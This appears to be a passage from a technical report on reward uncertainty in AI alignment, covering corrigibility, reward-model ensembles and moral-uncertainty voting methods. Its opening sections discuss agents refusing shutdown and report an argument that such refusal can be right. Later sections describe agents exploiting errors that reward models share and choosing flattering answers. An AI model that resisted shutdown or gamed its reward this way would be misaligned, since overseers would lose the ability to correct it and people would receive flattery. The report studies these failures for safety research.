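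Developers might try to prevent the agent from finishing its learning. If they make it believe that human behaviour is not evidence about the reward, it will not treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence either, and it has no reason to comply. If some uncertainty remains that no evidence could resolve, a risk-neutral agent maximises the average of the remaining candidate rewards as though it were a fixed reward.

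An assistant may remain uncertain about a person's goal even when the person acts perfectly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that an assistant cannot become certain of the goal from one action if that action is also best for another goal. For example, suppose the true goal has one best action and another goal has two, including that one. If the assistant initially considers both goals equally likely and assumes that people are equally likely to choose any of their best actions, seeing the shared action raises the probability of the true goal only to two thirds.

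Defenders of uncertain agents reply that the objection combines two problems. If the true reward is among the candidates and the agent reasons well, an agent that refuses shutdown because it can do better is right, and people would want it to continue. If the true reward is missing, the mistake is in the choice of candidates, and a programming error can defeat almost any approach to building a safe agent. Some defenders also think that complete learning is a long way off, and that an agent with much still to learn will have reasons to ask for help. They hope that better models of human judgement will arrive before those reasons disappear.

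The first reply is correct about where the fault lies, but it does not remove the critics' concern. They want the agent to accept correction because its designers may have left the truth off the list. This is a serious possibility with biased ratings, because the designers cannot tell from the ratings which offsets to include. The second reply is more useful in practice, provided the agent consults somebody who does not share the bias.

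### Ensembles of reward models

Developers can also get several candidate rewards by training several reward models, called an ensemble. In the simplest kind, the models differ only in the random numbers used to start their training. Coste and colleagues (2024) studied three ways of combining the models' scores: taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. The last two make the agent cautious about answers on which the models disagree. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as still the main way to measure uncertainty in reward models.

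Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that the three rules are limits or approximations of one formula:

cautious score = −β · ln E[exp(−r/β)]

The expectation is over the scores r that the models give. The formula gives a value close to their average when β is large and close to the lowest score when β is near zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula gives their average minus σ²/(2β), where σ² is their variance.

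For example, suppose eight models give an answer 5 and two give it 0. The average is 4 and the variance is also 4.

| β | Cautious score | Average minus σ²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | −4.0 |

In the last row, the approximation is lower than every model's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as a default for small ensembles, because a few models provide too little information about the exact shape of the distribution. They also derive an optimistic version of the formula, in which the same disagreement raises the score. With β = 1, this version gives 4.8 in this example. Whether uncertainty makes an agent cautious therefore depends on the decision rule.

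If all ten models overrate an answer equally, their scores do not reveal the error, and every rule for combining them leaves it in place. Penalising variance can even lead the agent to choose an answer that all the models overrate. Suppose the models' scores for an honest answer average 6 with a variance of 4, and every model gives a flattering answer 5.5. The honest answer has the higher average, but subtracting half the variance lowers its score to 4 and leaves the flattering answer at 5.5, so the agent chooses the flattering one.

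Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found this limitation in trained models. Ensembles outperformed single reward models, especially when their members differed from the first stage of training rather than only in the last. But agents still learned to exploit some errors, because every model in the ensemble made similar ones. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles in which the models share most of their network, which saves computation but may give them more errors in common.

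Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why disagreement misses these errors. In the simplest case, each model's error is the sum of a shared part c and an independent part u. For an ensemble of J models,

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

average disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

The second formula does not include the shared part. With five models and Var(u) = 1, raising Var(c) from 0 to 4 raises the variance of the average error from 0.2 to 4.2 but leaves the disagreement at 0.8. Afrin and Shihab prove that one cannot identify the shared part from the models' scores alone, for the same reason that one cannot identify a bias from a single overseer's ratings.

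They also calculate how much a search can exploit the remaining error. Suppose an agent picks the highest-scoring of K answers, and let v be the variance of the average error. If large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, the expected loss compared with the best of the K answers is at most

2 · √(2v · ln K)

With 32 answers, this is about 5.3 times the standard deviation of the average error.

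In one of their tests, four reward models reduced the error about as much as 1.5 independent ones would have. In another, they formed every possible ensemble from five models and had each ensemble choose among 32 answers to each school mathematics problem. The ensemble that averaged all five models' scores chose a correct answer for 10% of the 120 test problems, 2.8 percentage points more than single models did on average. For another 27%, a correct answer was available but the ensemble chose a wrong one. No other way of combining the scores was clearly better than averaging. The model that wrote the answers was weak, and only 3% of its answers were correct, so these results may not apply to stronger models.

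Measuring the shared error also requires an outside standard. Any random errors in that standard look like errors that all the reward models share. Afrin and Shihab show that two standards with unrelated errors can solve this, but such standards may be hard to find. Their two reference models had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions. They could not calculate a useful limit on the error from 80 pairs of mathematics answers, and they estimate that they would need about 100,000.

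### Candidate rewards in different units

Averaging candidate rewards requires a common scale. At p = 0.3, holding the report is better by 2.4 points under one candidate, and sending it is better by 4.6 under the other. The agent sends the report if the second candidate's probability is above about 34%. Multiplying all the second candidate's values by 100 lowers that threshold to about 0.5%. The multiplication would not affect an agent that was certain of the second candidate, but here it allows an improbable candidate to determine the agent's choice.

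The two candidate reward functions in this report share a scale because both come from the same ratings with different offsets. Separately trained reward models or different ethical theories may not share one. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) studied agents that are unsure which ethical theory is correct. They looked for methods that give each theory influence in proportion to its probability, however large or small the values it assigns.

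The first method, Nash voting, gives every theory the same budget of votes. For each theory, a program learns to spend the budget on votes for or against actions in the way that best serves that theory. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by that theory's probability, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. Changing a theory's units has no effect, because its budget stays the same.

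The method was tested on simulated trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will hit a group of people unless the agent intervenes. A utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while a rule-based theory counts only the harm that the agent causes. In a single decision under Nash voting, the more probable theory always won, no matter how many people were in danger, because the program voting for each theory spent its whole budget of votes on its preferred action, even when that action was only slightly better. When one budget had to cover two decisions, the programs became somewhat more sensitive to the stakes, because they had a reason to save votes.

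Nash voting also failed to find compromises. In one problem, the agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing. The utilitarian theory ranks pushing highest, and the rule-based theory ranks doing nothing highest. Diverting the trolley is acceptable under both theories, but Nash voting almost never chose it because neither theory ranks it first.

The second method, variance voting, takes the value a theory gives each available action, subtracts the theory's average over those actions, and divides by the standard deviation. The programs cannot vote strategically under this method. In training, the variance is averaged over the situations the agent encounters. The table applies the method to one decision with ten people on the track and gives the theories equal probability.

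| | Push | Divert | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian value | −1 | −2 | −10 |
| Rule-based value | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Utilitarian value, normalised | 0.83 | 0.58 | −1.41 |
| Rule-based value, normalised | −1.37 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Average of the normalised values | −0.27 | 0.49 | −0.21 |

Diverting the trolley wins. Multiplying all of one theory's original values by 100 would leave its normalised values unchanged.

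The drawback is that an action that isn't best under any theory can change the choice between the others. Suppose the agent can only divert the trolley towards one person or let it hit ten. In this single decision, normalisation gives both theories equal influence, so the agent diverts the trolley if the utilitarian theory has a probability above 50%. Adding a "doomsday" action worth −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the rule-based one greatly increases the spread of the utilitarian values, even though neither theory ranks it best. The difference between one victim and ten then counts for much less, and the agent diverts the trolley only if the utilitarian theory has a probability above about 77%. Ecoffet and Lehman found the same kind of shift in their simulations, while Nash voting was unaffected in that case.

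No voting method can avoid every such fault. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow implies that any voting method that involves no chance, always respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options must let one predetermined theory decide everything. Variance voting respects unanimous preferences. That is usually desirable, but it means the agent takes an action whenever every candidate reward is biased towards it.

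Ecoffet and Lehman also suggest asking experts to put the theories on a common scale, either directly or by judging what an uncertain agent should do in particular cases. The agent could then average the theories without normalising them. But the experts' judgements would also be ratings, and any bias the experts shared would affect the scale.
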